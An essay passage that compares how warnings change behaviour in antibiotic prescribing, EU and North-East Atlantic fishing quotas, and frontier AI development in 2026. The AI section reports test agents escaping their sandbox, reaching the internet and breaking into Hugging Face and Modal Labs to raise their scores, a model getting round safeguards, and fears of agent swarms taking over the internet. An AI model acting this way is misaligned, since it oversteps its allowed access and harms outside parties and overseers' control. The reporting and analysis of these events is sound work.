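This trial is the cleanest comparison of a general warning with specific feedback, because both took place in the same practices in the same winter. The leaflets gave patients a reason to use fewer antibiotics that many had heard before. The letter told doctors how they compared with their colleagues, which they probably didn't know. It also came from the country's most senior doctor, so a GP might conclude that officials were watching, although the letter threatened nothing. The trial can't show which of these features mattered. Telling households how their energy use compares with their neighbors' reduces it by similarly small amounts.

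The letter was a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves prices and permitted options as they were. It was cheap and it worked, but it reduced prescribing by only 3.3%, and only among the heaviest prescribers. If every practice in the top fifth responded the same way, England's total prescribing would fall by roughly 1%.

### Posters, prompts and rankings in American clinics

Daniella Meeker and colleagues ran two trials in the United States that changed the circumstances in which doctors prescribe. In the first, published in 2014, clinicians in Los Angeles put up a poster with their photograph and signature, promising patients that they would avoid unnecessary antibiotics. After twelve weeks, their rate of inappropriate prescribing was 19.7 percentage points lower than that of clinicians without a poster (*Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers' implementation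 of evidence-based guidelines*).

This is the largest effect among the randomized trials, but it deserves caution. Only 14 clinicians took part, and the true difference could be anywhere from 6 to 33 points. About half of the gap arose because prescribing went up among the clinicians without posters. In *Prescriber Commitment Posters to Increase Prudent Antibiotic Prescribing in English General Practice*, Sallis, Bondaronek and colleagues (2020) tested posters in almost 200 English practice units and found that they did not lower overall prescribing.

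The second trial, published in 2016, was much bigger, covering 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles for 18 months. It tested three changes, alone and in combination. One was a screen that appeared when a doctor began to order an antibiotic and suggested alternatives, such as other medicines or an information sheet for the patient.

Another intervention asked doctors for a written justification. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes how this worked in an earlier, smaller American experiment. The computer summarized the guideline for the patient's diagnosis and asked the doctor to type a reason for prescribing anyway. It warned that the reason would go into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the doctor typed nothing, the record would say that no justification was given. Doctors who cancelled the order did not have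 to write anything.

The third change was a monthly email telling each doctor whether they were among the top performers, those with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing.

Prescribing fell steeply in every group. In the practices that received only some education about the guidelines, it fell from about 24% of the relevant visits to 13%. Written justification lowered the rate by 7.0 percentage points more than education alone did, a result also given in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. The emails lowered it by 5.2 points more than education alone. Suggested alternatives appeared to lower it by 5.0 points more, but that difference was not statistically significant.

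| Measure | Starting level, or level in the comparison group | Absolute change | Duration | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French national campaign | 72.4 prescriptions per 100 people each winter | −15.8 | Five winters | No |
| English letter to heavy prescribers | 131.3 items per 1,000 people | −4.3 | Six months | Yes |
| English leaflets and posters for patients | 134.0 items per 1,000 people | +1.0, consistent with no effect | Four months | Yes |
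| Signed posters in Los Angeles | About 43% of relevant visits | −19.7 points | 12 weeks | Yes |
| Written justification | About 23% of relevant visits | −7.0 points | 18 months | Yes |
| Emails ranking doctors | About 20% of relevant visits | −5.2 points | 18 months | Yes |
| Suggested alternatives | About 22% of relevant visits | −5.0 points, consistent with no effect | 18 months | Yes |

The American figures look larger than the English ones partly because they count only visits for illnesses that should not be treated with antibiotics, while the English figures count every antibiotic that pharmacies dispensed, including the necessary ones.

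In 2017, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues reported on prescribing in the twelve months after the American trial's interventions stopped. In practices that had required a justification, inappropriate prescribing rose from about 6% of visits to about 10%, close to the 12% in practices that had never had any of the three interventions. In practices that had received the emails, inappropriate prescribing rose only slightly and stayed clearly below the comparison group. The researchers suggested that the emails may have led doctors to see careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor, whereas the justification box worked only while it was on the screen.

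An honest AI advisor that privately told a doctor that a prescription was unnecessary would resemble the suggested alternatives, which had the weakest evidence behind them. Written justification let colleagues see the doctor's reason, and the emails let the doctor see how colleagues behaved, neither of which a private warning does. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials with children, similarly found that holding doctors accountable or telling them about their own performance reduced prescribing more consistently than communication training or digital tools alone.

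### Feedback in Switzerland and default settings

Feedback has also failed in very large trials. Swiss researchers sent nearly 3,000 of the country's heaviest-prescribing primary care doctors quarterly reports on their antibiotic prescribing for two years, and overall prescribing did not fall. A later trial with more than 3,000 Swiss doctors used feedback that compared them with their colleagues, and it also found no reduction.

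Switzerland already uses few antibiotics by European standards, so its doctors may have had fewer unnecessary prescriptions to cut. The Swiss reports also lacked the authority of a letter from a chief medical officer. Both explanations are guesses. Early trials may also have exaggerated the benefit, since larger trials found smaller effects: nearly 20 points with 14 clinicians, 5 to 7 points with about 250, and no effect with thousands of Swiss doctors. These trials measured different things, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

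The evidence for changing default settings is weaker. Prescribing software shows some drugs first and automatically fills in the number of days of treatment, and a busy doctor may accept both. *Nudging healthcare professionals in clinical settings* lists a trial in which GPs around Chicago chose treatments for imaginary patients with respiratory infections. The way the computer menu presented the options changed how closely they followed the guidelines. The effect may be smaller in a real clinic, where patients can argue or come back the next day. A better default can shorten a course or replace one drug with another, but it won't stop a doctor who has already decided to prescribe something.

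### Paying for lower prescribing

From 2015, England's health service offered a bonus to its clinical commissioning groups, the local bodies that bought care for each area. Part of the bonus depended on whether GPs in the area prescribed fewer antibiotics. After the scheme began, prescribing fell by more than would be expected from the existing trend.

Nobody has shown how much of the fall in prescribing the scheme caused. It started everywhere at once, so, like the French campaign, it has no comparison group, and it began only months after the chief medical officer's letter. The money went to the commissioning groups, so GPs earned nothing extra for refusing an antibiotic and still had to face disappointed patients. If the bonus worked, it probably did so by giving local managers a reason to check each practice's figures and press the heaviest prescribers to change, which would make it a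 stronger form of the feedback in the letter.

### Resistance after prescribing falls

Even successful restraint may not reduce the harm. The health service in England cut its antibiotic use by 10.7% between 2019 and 2025, but bloodstream infections with resistant bacteria rose by 16.8%, to 21,129 cases, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026). Cases might have risen faster without the cut. Older people get most of these infections, and England has more older people every year. Resistant bacteria also arrive from countries where antibiotic use is growing, and resistance genes can persist long after a drug has fallen out of common use. The agency warns that England cannot rely only on using fewer antibiotics.

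Other examples are more encouraging. In France, the share of pneumococci (a common cause of pneumonia) that were resistant to penicillin fell from 47% to 32% between 2001 and 2006, although some children were by then getting a vaccine against these bacteria. After Israeli health authorities restricted the use of ciprofloxacin nationwide, the share of *E. coli* in urine samples that were resistant to this family of drugs fell from 12% to 9%. *Antimicrobial Stewardship* reports that the improvement disappeared as soon as doctors prescribed more of these drugs again.

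## Overfishing: ministers who set quotas above scientific advice

Fishing quotas offer a more precise test of whether warnings change behavior than climate change or antibiotics do. Every year, scientists calculate how many tonnes of each major fish stock European boats can safely catch the following year. A stock is a population of one species that scientists assess and governments manage as a unit. The small group of ministers and officials who set the quotas have all read the same advice, yet they often set them above the scientists' figure, even though their own fishers lose most if a stock collapses.

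### How scientists and ministers set a catch limit

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that governments fund, provides the advice for the North-East Atlantic. For mackerel, its experts combine catch records, surveys of eggs and fish, and data from tagged fish to estimate the total weight of the adults that will spawn. They then work out the catch that would meet a goal, usually maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that boats can take year after year without shrinking the stock.

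The calculation uses two thresholds for the size of the spawning stock. If the stock falls below the upper one, ICES lowers the recommended fishing pressure in proportion. If it falls below the lower one, the adults may produce too few young to replace themselves, and ICES recommends a catch that gives the stock a reasonable chance of recovering.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, turns the scientific advice into proposed catch limits, and the member states' fisheries ministers set the final ones. Each state gets a fixed percentage of every EU limit, based on its historical catches, so a minister who wants more fish for national boats usually has to get the limit raised for everyone. For stocks shared with neighbors such as Norway, the EU first has to negotiate a total with those countries, and nothing forces them to agree.

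A quota cut hurts fishers this year, while the larger stock it allows comes later and also benefits other countries' boats. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments over limits were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

### How far EU limits exceeded the advice

Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016), in *Landing the blame*, collected about 3,000 EU decisions on catch limits from 2001 to 2015. Half had matching ICES advice, and ministers set about seven in ten of those limits above it. The excess averaged 20%, or roughly 470,000 tonnes a year.

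The excess shrank from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but ministers continued to set about seven in ten limits above the advice. Repeated warnings may have helped reduce the excess, and so may the recovery plans that the EU introduced in 2002. Some stocks had also begun to recover, which made the advice easier to follow.

Ministers departed furthest from scientific advice when it called for the largest cuts. Spain and Portugal faced the deepest recommended cuts and received the largest excess over the advice, 37%. An earlier study that Carpenter and colleagues cite found that between 1984 and 1992 ministers followed the advice well only when it called for small changes. Because ministers negotiate in private, *Landing the blame* had to infer which countries pushed for higher limits from which ones gained. The New Economics Foundation (2017), the British think tank where Carpenter worked, argued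 that this secrecy leaves ministers "not on the hook" when they ignore scientists.

A 2013 EU law required ministers to bring fishing on all stocks to sustainable levels by 2015 where possible, and by 2020 at the latest. Progress soon stalled. According to LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016), the Commission counted 36 stocks with sustainable limits for 2016, the same number as for 2015. After the deadline passed, *Landing the Blame* (Carpenter, 2020) found that ministers were still setting limits above the scientific advice. For 2026, the European Commission (2025) put the share of Atlantic limits in line with sustainable-yield advice at 81%. This is a clear improvement, but the law covers every stock, as the EU's scientific committee has stressed in a passage quoted by the Pelagic Advisory Council (PelAC, 2025), through which fishing companies and environmental groups advise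 the EU.

### Mackerel: agreement on the total but not on the shares

North-East Atlantic mackerel swim through the waters of the EU, Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland, and through international waters where Russia fishes. Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 159,263 tonnes in 2011, as mackerel became common much farther north and west. Iceland and the Faroes demanded larger shares of the catch, and the countries that had long caught the fish refused to give up theirs. Since 2010 each state has declared its own quota instead of agreeing on a common set.

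ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) gives the advice, quotas and catches for each year, here in thousands of tonnes:

| Year | ICES advice | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
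| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (estimate) | 31% |

The row for 2025 is the most instructive. In October 2024 all six coastal states met in London and agreed on a total mackerel catch of 576,958 tonnes, the amount ICES advised, according to Baird Maritime's *North-East Atlantic coastal states reach agreement on mackerel, blue whiting and herring*. ICES presented evidence there that the stock was declining significantly, so each government knew of the danger and knew that the others did too. But they didn't agree on how to divide the total, and the quotas that the fishing countries then declared exceeded it by 32%.

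Common knowledge of the danger and an agreed total were therefore not enough. Scientists can calculate how much everyone together should catch, but not who should catch less. A country that holds back for ten years may also weaken its later claim to a share, because governments use past catches to support such claims.

The governments have still not agreed on how to divide the quotas, despite pressure from buyers. Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*, a report in the Russian trade press, describes an alliance of 58 companies that is pressing for a settlement. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, no longer certifies any of the region's fisheries for mackerel, blue whiting or Atlanto-Scandian herring. It estimates that over the past decade boats caught about 7.5 million tonnes more of these three fish than scientists advised.

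### The dispute over the total for 2026

In September 2025, ICES advised a mackerel catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70% less than its advice for 2025. The spawning stock had fallen to about 2.7 million tonnes, below the lower threshold of about 3.1 million. ICES had also changed its assessment methods, which explains part of the drop.

In December, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025). This was 72% above the advice. They described the deal as a response to the stock's decline, and the total was a large cut from the year before.

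Their number came from ICES, which had listed it as an alternative scenario, calculated with its standard formula for a stock below the upper threshold. A healthy mackerel stock can withstand a fishing pressure of 0.191 on ICES's scale. The stock was at about 67% of the upper threshold, so the formula gives 0.191 × 0.67, or about 0.127, which corresponds to a catch of 299,010 tonnes.

Experts within ICES disagreed about whether to stop there. Its mackerel working group estimated the number of young fish from the years since 2014, which gave the higher figure. The group that drafts the final advice used only the years since 2017, when fewer young mackerel had survived. On that assumption the formula would probably leave the stock below the lower threshold, so the group lowered the recommended catch until the stock had an even chance of recovering above it by 2027. In its *Pelagic Advisory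 Council MIRIA preparatory meeting statement* (2026), PelAC accepted the final advice but complained that the drafting group had overruled the experts without explaining its decision well.

ICES published the expected result of each choice:

| Catch in 2026 | Spawning stock in 2027 | Chance that it is still below the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 million tonnes | 39% |
| 174,357 tonnes (the advice) | 3.07 million tonnes | 50% |
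| 299,010 tonnes (the four states) | 2.96 million tonnes | 57% |
| 755,143 tonnes (as in 2025) | 2.59 million tonnes | 79% |

A minister could read this table and conclude that 125,000 more tonnes of fish were worth a 7-point increase in the risk. That choice is defensible for a single year, but ministers face a similar one every year, and ICES reports that catches have exceeded its advice by an average of 39% since 2010.

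Governments also presented the decision favorably. WeAreAquaculture reported with some surprise, in *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*, that the Faroese government had announced that the total followed the ICES principle for sustainable yield. The Scottish minister Mairi Gougeon said that it gave the industry stability. An honest adviser could have told each of them that the advised figure was 174,357 tonnes, but they already knew. An adviser asked for the highest catch with some scientific support could have found 299,010 tonnes just as easily.

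By contrast, the EU set a provisional limit for the first half of 2026 at 90% of the ICES figure, or 156,921 tonnes according to Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* (2025). Europêche, which represents the EU fishing industry, protested that its members would suffer for other countries' irresponsibility.

*ICES advice*, from the Irish seafood agency BIM, estimated that the ICES total would reduce Ireland's mackerel quota from 39,914 tonnes to about 10,907. The same share of the four states' total would have given Irish boats about 18,700. If Ireland followed the advice while its neighbors did not, it would give up nearly 8,000 tonnes of mackerel, and boats from other countries would get most of any benefit to the stock.

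The excess for 2026 therefore came from both a total set above the advice and claims that added up to more than that total. According to World Fishing, the four-state deal held the claims of all the coastal states to around 107.5% of the total, compared with almost 118% without it. Russia claimed another 22.5%, which brought the claims to 130% of 299,010 tonnes, or about 389,000 tonnes. The higher total accounts for about 125,000 tonnes of the excess, and the overlapping claims account for about 90,000. The true sum was probably somewhat lower because the EU started from the smaller total, although a Commission warning reposted by cmscoms, an industry news site, put the possible catch at more than 400,000 tonnes. If every government had accepted the ICES total but kept its claimed share, the quotas would still have exceeded the advice by 30%.

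### Russia's quota and the measures against it

Russia set its own mackerel quota for 2026 at 67,548 tonnes. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) describes how the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, responded in June. They adopted an EU proposal that capped Russian mackerel catches in those waters at 1,495 tonnes. They also barred their vessels from refueling Russian boats that exceed the cap or taking fish from them at sea. The EU, Britain and Iceland closed their ports to vessels carrying mackerel above the limit.

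Russia objected, and under NEAFC's rules a member that objects in time does not have to comply. The other members can still make fishing more expensive for it by refusing its trawlers fuel and a place to unload far from home. The ozone treaty similarly restricted trade with countries that had not joined. The measures took effect on 28 August 2026, but the EU began applying them on 3 July and turned vessels away from its ports that summer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

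The European Commission called the measures insufficient. Russian vessels transfer fish at sea more than 100 times a year in NEAFC waters without proper monitoring. Some NEAFC members also deal separately with Russia. In December 2026 the Faroes gave Russia a mackerel quota of 4,959 tonnes for 2027, 758 more than the year before, in exchange for cod and haddock quotas for Faroese boats in Russian waters. The Faroes kept their bans on two Russian shipping companies, as Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027* (2026) reported.

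The Commission blamed the poor state of the stock on years of overfishing, "particularly by the Russian Federation". The ICES catch records don't support singling Russia out. Russian boats took 84,526 tonnes in 2024, about 9% of the catch, while Norway took 250,186 and Britain 225,562. Russia's quota for 2026 was smaller than its 2024 catch, but a bigger share of a much smaller total. Punishing Russia was easier for the other governments than settling their own shares, and it addressed a smaller part of the overfishing.

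### The doubled advice for 2027

In autumn 2026, ICES raised its advised mackerel catch by 102%, to 352,938 tonnes. According to Local.fo, the spawning stock had recovered above the critical threshold. This recovery does not necessarily mean that ministers were right to exceed the advised catch.

One year's increase in the advice can't show that overfishing was harmless. The increase starts from an unusually low figure, and the new advice is still 39% below the advice for 2025. The advice can also swing sharply when a stock is close to a threshold, because ICES applies a stricter rule below it. ICES had given the stock a 43% chance of being above the lower threshold in 2027 even with the four states' higher catch, so a recovery was never unlikely. Its forecasts depended heavily on assumptions about young fish that scientists had not yet counted, and the first working group may have been closer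 to the truth about those fish.

In October the six coastal states agreed to a total in line with the new advice, as Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту* reported. This does not show that governments had become more willing to follow scientists either. The total was almost 54,000 tonnes higher than the one the four states had chosen for 2026, so accepting it required no reduction. The six again agreed on a total but not on shares, the combination that produced the 31% excess of 2025.

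The EU's own stocks are a stricter test, because some of them need cuts. *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission's proposals include catching 15% less sole in the Bay of Biscay and 35% less red seabream around Iberia. The southern hake limit would fall by only 20%, because the EU's plan for these waters caps how much a limit may change in a year. Ministers are due to decide on 14 and 15 December 2026.

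### The Baltic decision of October 2026

In the Baltic Sea, the EU controls nearly all the fishing and the shares among its members are fixed. The Commission had proposed raising the limit for central Baltic herring by 49%. Ministers raised it by 71%, to about 165,000 tonnes, which was still below the level that ICES recommended, according to The Brussels Times (2026). Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether ministers are judged against the Commission's proposals or against scientific advice.

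For three other stocks, western cod, eastern cod and western herring, ICES advised no catch at all. Boats pursuing other fish can't entirely avoid these, so the EU allows a small unintentional catch, or by-catch. The Commission proposed reducing these allowances, based on the by-catches countries reported in 2025. PortNews' *EU ministers open Baltic Sea quota talks* (2026) gives the proposed limits, and RMF24 (2026), a Polish broadcaster, gives the existing ones.

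| Stock | Limit in 2026 | Commission's proposal for 2027 | Ministers' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Baltic cod | 266 tonnes | 31 tonnes | 266 tonnes |
| Eastern Baltic cod | 430 tonnes | 211 tonnes | 430 tonnes |
| Western Baltic herring | 788 tonnes | 437 tonnes | 788 tonnes |

Poland opposed the cuts, and Latvia objected that its eastern cod allowance would drop to 18 tonnes. These amounts are tiny, but EU rules require crews to land most of what they catch and count it against a quota. A boat that has used up its cod allowance may therefore have to stop fishing for plaice, so a small cod quota can close a much more valuable fishery.

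The higher limits change little if the reported by-catches were accurate, because boats are not using them. But if crews catch more cod than they report, the unused allowance hides the unreported catch, which harms a badly depleted stock. Ministers did not ignore the warnings, since they kept the ban on recreational cod fishing and the closed season for herring. However, those restrictions covered fish that boats could no longer catch in quantity anyway, and ministers refused new ones that might have stopped boats from working.

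### American law: a ceiling that scientists set

The Magnuson–Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries law in the United States, has eight regional councils propose catch limits, and many council members come from the fishing industry. Before 2006, councils could depart from their scientific advisers' recommendations. Congress then amended the law so that a council's annual limit may not exceed the level its scientific committee recommends. Councils must also prepare measures to apply if boats exceed the limit, such as a shorter season the next year.

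The results are good on the whole. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal agency that oversees the system, counts about 50 stocks rebuilt since 2000. In recent years it has found overfishing in fewer than one in ten of the stocks whose status it knows. Much of the credit belongs to an earlier amendment, passed in 1996, that required councils to rebuild overfished stocks, generally within ten years. In the working paper *Regulating Biological Resources*, the economists Eyal Frank and Kimberly Oremus compared the American stocks covered by this rule with other stocks, including European ones that would have met its criteria. The American stocks grew by roughly half relative to the comparison groups, and catches and revenue later rose too.

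European and American officials had similar kinds of scientific advice, so a difference in information is unlikely to explain the gap. American councils had less freedom to ignore that advice. The comparison is imperfect because the fisheries differ in many other ways and European stocks more often cross national borders.

A rule that binds quotas to scientific advice also carries the scientists' mistakes into the quotas. A 2008 assessment of Gulf of Maine cod suggested a strong recovery, and another three years later found far fewer fish. The rule also can't protect a stock from warming water. Billions of snow crabs died in the Bering Sea after a marine heatwave, and Alaska closed the fishery in 2022. Finally, the rule gives industry a reason to contest the scientists' assumptions instead of the council's vote, much as the mackerel dispute centered on which years ICES used to estimate the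 number of young fish.

The rule does not cover every fishery. Atlantic coast states manage menhaden, a small oily fish that striped bass and ospreys eat, through a joint commission. In November 2026, its board rejected deeper cuts and voted 11 to 7 to lower the catch limit from 186,840 tonnes to 170,000 in 2027 and 155,000 in 2028 (Shore Daily News, *ASMFC approves phased cuts to menhaden catch limits*, 2026). Menhaden are not officially overfished, and the dispute is over a stricter target that leaves more food for predators. Conservation groups pointed out that the 2027 limit was above the industry's 2025 catch.

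The federal rule works partly because one government has authority over all the boats in its waters and can decide who gets the fish. No government has that authority over North-East Atlantic mackerel, so the coastal states would first have to agree to give it to someone.

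## AI developers who warn about the race they are in

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI systems. Since 2023, several of their chief executives have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, whereas fisheries ministers hear about the danger of overfishing from scientists. The executives have kept building AI, usually explaining that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

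### From a public statement to a staff letter

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organizers wanted, among other things, to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and a public list of rivals' names does this well. IT Brew (2023) counted more than 350 signatories but noted that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, was not among them.

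The statement committed nobody to any action. Anthropic had made a firmer promise in its own safety policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it made that promise conditional. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this exception usually applies.

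In July 2026 employees of these companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not demand an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Within days 1,324 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but said the need would come "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

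### Break-ins and the pauses that followed

A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed a serious accident during a test of how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computers. The agents escaped the locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to raise their scores. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

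OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer and again later in the year. The lengths of the August pauses below come from the companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Pause in 2026 | What came before it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs | Two weeks for training aimed at release; until 28 August for its largest planned run |
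| Anthropic, August | Its models broke into other companies' systems during tests | Several weeks, for riskier training and outside hacking tests |
| OpenAI, September | An internal model got around safeguards to reach the internet | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, until January |

Three of the four pauses followed an accident inside the company that paused. The accidents probably influenced the November delay too. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei insisted this delay was different, but Amodei had already named the Hugging Face attack as one of two things that convinced him to slow down. The executives had known about the general danger for years, but in July they learned that their own security could fail.

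The companies did not coordinate a pause. Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Yet Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI had also resumed releases by then. It launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model rated "critical" for cybersecurity, on 6 November, according to a headline beside Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

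### Amodei's proposal and the White House accord

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet through hijacked computers.

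Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one a company can take alone. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

Altman agreed almost at once, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the idea. President Trump was skeptical. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that train AI, rejected the call for a slowdown, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

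On 29 September Trump and six executives, including Amodei, Musk and Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

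The accord is non-binding, like the targets under the Paris Agreement, but it asks for less. Countries at least have to name a figure for their emissions, while none of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may advance. This helps explain why Huang could sign it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

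### The essays of 30 November

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in this way. Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic first wanted to improve alignment and protect the model better against theft. It moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

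Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The voluntary wait is at most a quarter of the proposed legal one, which roughly indicates how much less restraint a company will show alone than it says it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and argued that self-regulation is inadequate because a single company that breaks the rules could endanger the public.

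Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They did not say what government should do or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits.

Executives were also arguing openly about something close to gradual disempowerment. Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will, and Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports these remarks alongside Anthropic's share prospectus, which told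 investors that every new Claude speeds up work on its successor and that in September the model wrote more than 90% of the code the company added. Having Claude write code that people review does not transfer power to it. But Greenblatt's argument for loyal advisors depends on leaders changing course once they see where it leads, and although these leaders see the risk, they have so far changed only how fast they are moving.

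### Would a less careful rival take the lead?

Amodei defends continuing to develop powerful AI by arguing that many companies and states can build it. If a careful company stops, he argues, the others will go on, and an authoritarian state may build it first. He also argues that a careful company in the lead can get the others to improve their safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take far more interest in it. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

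The leading developers know about the danger and know that their rivals do too, but they are less certain how their rivals are acting on it. OpenAI admitted that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Fisheries scientists publish each country's catch, but no public record shows who is training what. Embedded evaluators could fill this gap if every company let them in and allowed them to report their findings.

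Companies have held back alone for short periods, but doing so puts them at a competitive disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. OpenAI likewise said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". This disadvantage could explain why the companies' pauses last only weeks.

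The weakness of the argument is that every company can make it about every other. It also assumes that rivals would go just as fast if the careful company slowed down. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's racing makes others race too. If he is right, a leader that slows down relieves some of the pressure on its rivals and gives up less than the companies fear. Google's releases during the autumn are evidence against his view, but a few weeks is too short to see whether rivals would slow down too.

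The argument is stronger when the rival is China. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and he believes an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, a slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. He wants to preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress. He would therefore pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

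It is hard to tell from the companies' statements whether they face a coordination problem or a social dilemma. Amodei and Altman both say they want everyone to slow down together, but a company that hoped to gain by breaking such a deal would say the same thing as one that would keep to it. A law would help in either case. The companies may need government approval even to make a deal, since competitors who agree to slow down could be breaking the rules against cartels. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

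### Success, false alarm or good business

The record can also support the view that warnings work. Less than three months after his first essay, Amodei had brought outside evaluators into Anthropic, delayed its next model and reassigned staff. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the announcement on LessWrong, called these actions costly. Fisheries ministers took far longer to bring their quotas closer to the advice. Years of warnings may also have changed how the companies understood the July break-ins, which they could otherwise have treated as a security flaw to repair. Still, Amodei wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. The warnings may have prepared the companies to act, but the pauses came after the accidents.

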